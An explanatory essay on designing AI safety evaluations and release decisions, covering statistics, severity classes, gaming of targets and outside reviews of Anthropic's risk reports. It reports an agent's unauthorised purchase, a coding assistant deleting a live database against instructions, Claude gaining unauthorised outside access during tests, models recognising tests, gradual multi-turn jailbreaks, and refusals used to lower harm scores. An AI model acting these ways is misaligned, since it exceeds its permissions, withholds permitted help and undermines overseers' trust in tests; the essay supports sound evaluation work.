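1. Name the decision. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) lists three that rest on safety tests: whether to release a model, which safeguards to ship with it, and what the next round of safety training should focus on. The developer should also name the alternative. If it would otherwise keep its current model in service, the new one has to beat that model, not a perfect one.
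2. Define severity classes by their consequences. Rabanser and colleagues cite an unauthorised purchase by OpenAI's Operator agent and a live database that Replit's coding assistant deleted against instructions. A customer can usually get a refund, but the harm from the deletion depends on whether anyone kept a backup. Two experts should sort the same examples separately, because frequent disagreement means that the definitions are too vague.
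3. Choose the population of uses, including the unit. If a failure occurs once in 100,000 messages and conversations run to 20 messages, it affects about one conversation in 5,000. People who are trying to misuse the system need a population of their own.
4. Choose a statistic for each class. A mean suits ordinary failures, and a failure rate with an upper bound suits severe ones. For catastrophes too rare to measure, the developer needs an argument about causes and safeguards, because a test without failures would say almost nothing.
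5. Set sample sizes by working back from the smallest difference that would change the decision. The budget should include people to check the automated judge. If the severe class needs more runs than anyone can afford, the developer should find that out now and plan to decide some other way.
6. Fix the rule before testing, including who settles borderline cases and how many attempts a system gets. If an unsafe system has a 5% chance of passing a test, a developer who can submit ten such systems has a 40% chance of getting at least one through.
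7. Audit afterwards. The developer compares failures in real use with what the tests predicted, searches for kinds that the tests missed, and confirms that the safeguards were running.

Choosing the population is hard because a test of single messages can miss problems that build up over several messages. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that, according to Anthropic, people extract harmful information by escalating gradually, so a model that handles the first message well may fail by the fifth. Some safety tests also run with the usual safeguards off to measure the model's baseline behaviour, so their results don't describe the product that customers use.

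Rules also change between tests. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons among the changes since the previous edition. A company may have good reasons to revise a threshold, but outsiders can judge the revision only if they also see the result under the old threshold.

Audits can miss incidents too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 141,000 transcripts that found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during tests. While assembling files for METR, Anthropic discovered that the scan had missed a set of transcripts with internet access, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet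 access, and Claude reviewed those, finding the same four incidents and no others as severe. How reassuring this is depends on how well Claude spots such incidents, which the search couldn't establish.

Sometimes the failure is that a safeguard is off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters were off for these chats from May 2025 to April 2026. A daily count of the chats the filters had screened probably would have revealed the problem, but more thorough testing of the filters wouldn't have.

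### Three designs applied to one choice

Suppose a company has to choose between two versions of an agent. Version A has ordinary failures on 8% of tasks and severe failures on 1 in 100,000. Version B has ordinary failures on 4% and severe failures on 3 in 100,000. An ordinary failure does 1 unit of harm, perhaps ten minutes of someone's time lost, and a severe failure does S units.

The first design adds everything up into one weighted expected loss per task:

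A: 0.08 + 0.00001 × S and B: 0.04 + 0.00003 × S.

The two are equal when 0.00002 × S = 0.04, so B is better when the loss from a severe failure, S, is below 2,000 units. At ten minutes a unit, that is about 330 hours, or two months of one person's work.

| Cost of a severe failure | Expected loss, A | Expected loss, B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.081 | 0.043 | B |
| 2,000 | 0.100 | 0.100 | Tie |
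| 10,000 | 0.180 | 0.340 | A |

A weighted loss works well when one organisation bears all the losses and can express them in the same unit, such as repair time or refunds. Every improvement changes the score, and there is no threshold for results to cluster at. But someone has to choose S, the weight of a severe failure relative to an ordinary one, and the developer can then trade one kind of failure for the other. With S at 2,000, cutting ordinary failures by two percentage points offsets one more severe failure per 100,000 tasks. This trade is hard to defend if the severe failures injure people who don't benefit from the reduction in ordinary ones.

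The second design limits the rate of severe failures and maximizes typical performance within that limit. With a limit of 2 in 100,000, A qualifies and B doesn't, whatever the value of S. This design suits irreversible harm and harm that nobody can agree how to quantify. Unlike a tail target alone, it also rewards improvements in typical performance.

Rabanser and colleagues favour something close to this. They keep safety out of their overall score and treat any deterioration in their safety measures as violating a hard constraint. A hard constraint is the right structure, but wording it to rule out any deterioration is too strict for the sample.

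If two agents each break a rule on 5% of runs and each is tested 130 times, as in the study, the second will appear worse than the first about 44% of the time by chance. A workable constraint against deterioration therefore needs either a margin for chance differences or more runs.

By the rule of three, showing that a system's severe failure rate is below the ceiling of 2 in 100,000 takes 150,000 runs without a severe failure. Version A's true rate is below the ceiling, but it would complete that many runs without a severe failure only 22% of the time. Version B would do so about 1% of the time. The company will therefore most likely release neither.

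A strict ceiling can also make a system much less useful to ordinary users. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reproduces a letter in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends the company's biology filters. Amodei wants zero tolerance for help with biological weapons and accepts a significant number of needless blocks as a result, though biologists joke about the filters and competitors advertise their own as more permissive. That tradeoff may well be justified for a harm on that scale, but the company should measure the needless blocks and publish the result next to the ceiling.

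A ceiling on severe failures, like the four-hour limit in hospitals, provides no incentive to improve a system that already meets it. A developer can fix this by continuing to penalize severe failures below the ceiling and aiming for the lowest weighted loss among the systems that qualify.

The third design makes expected shortfall the headline. Its result depends heavily on the share of outcomes it covers.

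| Headline measure | Cost of a severe failure above which A is better |
|---|---|
| Mean loss | 2,000 |
| Expected shortfall, worst 10% | 2,000 |
| Expected shortfall, worst 5% | About 500 |
| Expected shortfall, worst 1% | 1 |

The share of worst tasks chosen for the metric implicitly sets how much severe failures count relative to ordinary ones. Both versions fail on less than 10% of tasks, so the worst 10% contains every failure and ranks the versions exactly as the mean does. The worst 1% consists entirely of failures for both versions, so halving the ordinary failure rate doesn't affect it. By this measure, A wins whenever a severe failure is assigned a larger loss than an ordinary one, even at a loss of 100, where B's total loss is little more than half of A's.

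Expected shortfall works best when losses are finely graded and the worst share contains many serious cases. But only one in 5,000 of the tasks in A's worst 5% is a severe failure, and the rest are ordinary ones.

### Expected shortfall in practice

*SHARP* uses this design for social harm. Three language models scored the answers that 11 models gave to 901 socially sensitive prompts, rating bias, fairness, ethics and factual reliability from 0 to 1. Apart from a tiny constant that keeps the logarithm finite, the method combines the four scores, h, as

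H = 1 − Π(1 − h) and L = −log(1 − H).

The headline result is the mean of L over the worst 5% of prompts, about 45 prompts. Because L is logarithmic, it separates very bad answers whose H values are all close to 1. For example, an H of 0.99 gives an L of 4.6, and an H of 0.999 gives an L of 6.9.

The overall scores in the paper's results table don't include an example of its main result, that models with similar average risk can differ more than twofold in the tail. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet have nearly the same mean, at 0.46 and 0.45, and their tail scores, 3.50 and 3.78, differ by 8%. They are also the only models that swap places when the ranking is by tail score instead of mean. Any two models whose tail scores differ at least twofold have means that differ by a factor of 2.8 or more. From the best model to the worst, the mean rises 14-fold and the tail score fivefold.

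So a buyer who had used the mean would have reached almost the same conclusions, and *SHARP* is weak evidence that current models with similar means often have very different tails.

Its advice on using the scores is more convincing. Many neighbouring models have overlapping intervals, so the paper recommends sorting models into tiers and excluding any whose tail score (expected shortfall) is above a stated limit. With a limit of 4, five of the 11 would qualify, and a company could choose the most useful of those. The company would have to measure usefulness separately, because a model can get a low harm score by refusing to answer. It should also use other judges, since two of the three were among the models tested, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came first.

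### Deciding without 784,000 runs

Telling the ordinary failure rates of versions A and B apart takes about 550 runs of each version, but telling their severe failure rates apart takes about 784,000. Few companies can run and check that many before a release, though often they don't need to.

B has 4 fewer ordinary failures than A per 100 tasks. Even if A never failed severely, B would be better as long as its severe failure rate multiplied by S was below 0.04. With S at 100, the company needs to show only that B's severe failure rate is below 4 in 10,000. That takes 7,500 runs of B without a severe failure, which B has an 80% chance of achieving. The company doesn't need to test A for severe failures.

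If S is 10,000, the same argument would require a bound of 4 in a million, which B can't meet. The company then has several options.

To minimise expected loss, the company needs a best estimate of each version's severe failure rate, and it can use earlier results to make that estimate. The difference between versions need not be statistically significant. Suppose the company runs each version 100,000 times and sees one severe failure from A and three from B. If the previous model had two in 100,000, and the company weights that result equally with the new test, the estimates become 1.5 and 2.5 in 100,000. The severe-failure loss S at which A and B break even then rises from 2,000 to 4,000. A is still the better choice if S is 10,000, but if S is 3,000, the raw counts favour A and the combined estimates favour B. The company has to judge how much weight the old model deserves, and should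 do so before seeing the counts.

Reducing the loss from severe failures can settle the choice between A and B without another run. If backups cut the loss from a deleted database from 10,000 units to 500, B's expected loss is 0.055 and A's is 0.085. This is often the best option because it helps whichever version has the higher rate of severe failures.

A staged release can supply the missing runs. A company that has a million uses a day and splits its traffic evenly gets 784,000 uses of each version in less than two days. It should also expect about 31 severe failures in that time, three-quarters of them from B. That may be acceptable if the failures are lost drafts and the company compensates the users, but not if they are injuries.

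The rule should specify in advance what happens if the harm is irreversible and none of these options is enough. Keeping the current system is a reasonable default only if its severe failure rate is better known or its ordinary failures are tolerable.

The published result should let a reader repeat the decision with a different S. For B, after 10,000 runs, it might read "400 ordinary failures (95% interval 3.6% to 4.4%) and no severe failures (95% upper bound 3 in 10,000)". Without the upper bound, a reader could not tell that, with S at 2,000, severe failures could still cause a loss of up to 0.6 per task, 15 times the loss from ordinary failures. Ryan reports that Anthropic also recommends documenting the test settings, since details such as the order of the answer options can change scores.

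### Signs that a target is distorting the work

A developer's score can improve for good or bad reasons, and the score alone won't distinguish them.

| Warning sign | What may be happening | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Results bunch just inside the line | Developers are trimming failures to fit, or fixing only the nearest cases | Compare counts in narrow bands on each side, and the mean loss beyond the line |
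| Refusals rise | The system is withdrawing from risky cases | Measure refusals of safe requests, separately for each subject |
| Extremes improve but medians don't | Effort has moved to the tail, or the worst cases have moved elsewhere | Compare the whole distribution before and after, and total harm |
| Gains appear only on known tests | Developers have trained for the test, or the model recognises it | Use fresh private tasks, then logs from real use |
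| Failures disappear entirely | The judge or monitor is missing them | Plant known failures, and confirm that the monitor ran |

The check for bunching needs little data. If 100 results fall in a narrow band around the line, a smooth distribution would put about 50 on each side, give or take 10. An 80–20 split would be very unlikely by chance.

None of these signs proves misconduct. Refusals can rise because more people are sending harmful requests, which is why the check uses safe requests. Ozone peaks fell faster than medians partly because of chemistry. A limit on rare failures may leave the median unchanged because the median user never had a problem.

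Comparing gains on public and fresh tasks indicates how much of an improvement is general. If a score rises from 90% to 96% on the public tasks but from 90% to 91% on fresh ones of the same difficulty, only about one of the six points reflects a general improvement. Fresh tasks are less useful if the model can tell when it is being tested. Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, reports Anthropic's concern that its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, and that its ways of measuring this are imperfect. Logs from real use are a better check, although a model that knows it is being monitored might behave differently there too.

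### When the evidence can't support "low"

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* covers its models up to 15 July 2026. The Next Web reports that the company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" in February to "low". Neither term is a measured failure rate. Anthropic supports its estimate with a series of claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit much of the remaining harm.

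In October, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that the company had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

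The doubt about detection is the most serious. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is severely misaligned, and an assessment clears 99% of sound models. If it also clears 80% of misaligned models, a clean result lowers the chance of misalignment only to about 8%. If it clears only 5% of them, the chance falls to about 0.6%. Readers can't tell from a clean result which kind of assessment produced it, so a company has to publish how often its methods catch misalignment that researchers have planted. Even that rate may not show how well the methods catch misalignment that arises naturally.

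Jurkovic and colleagues describe their October review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they assessed the argument without testing the models. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. Its feedback led to minor changes but did not alter the conclusions.

METR (2026) had criticised an earlier claim on similar grounds in May, when it found that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. In November, with much more access to internal data, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that this risk had been low for the July models, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

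According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied to METR's November work by saying that many of its conclusions matched his own. He accepted that Anthropic's redactions made the work harder for others to check, but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up. That is a fair reason to withhold a method, but it leaves readers relying on METR's judgement where they can't inspect the evidence.

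In the same work, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. This matters for the October finding because a claim of low risk based on limited capabilities weakens as models become more capable. A company making such a claim should name the capabilities that would invalidate it and test for them before relying on it again.
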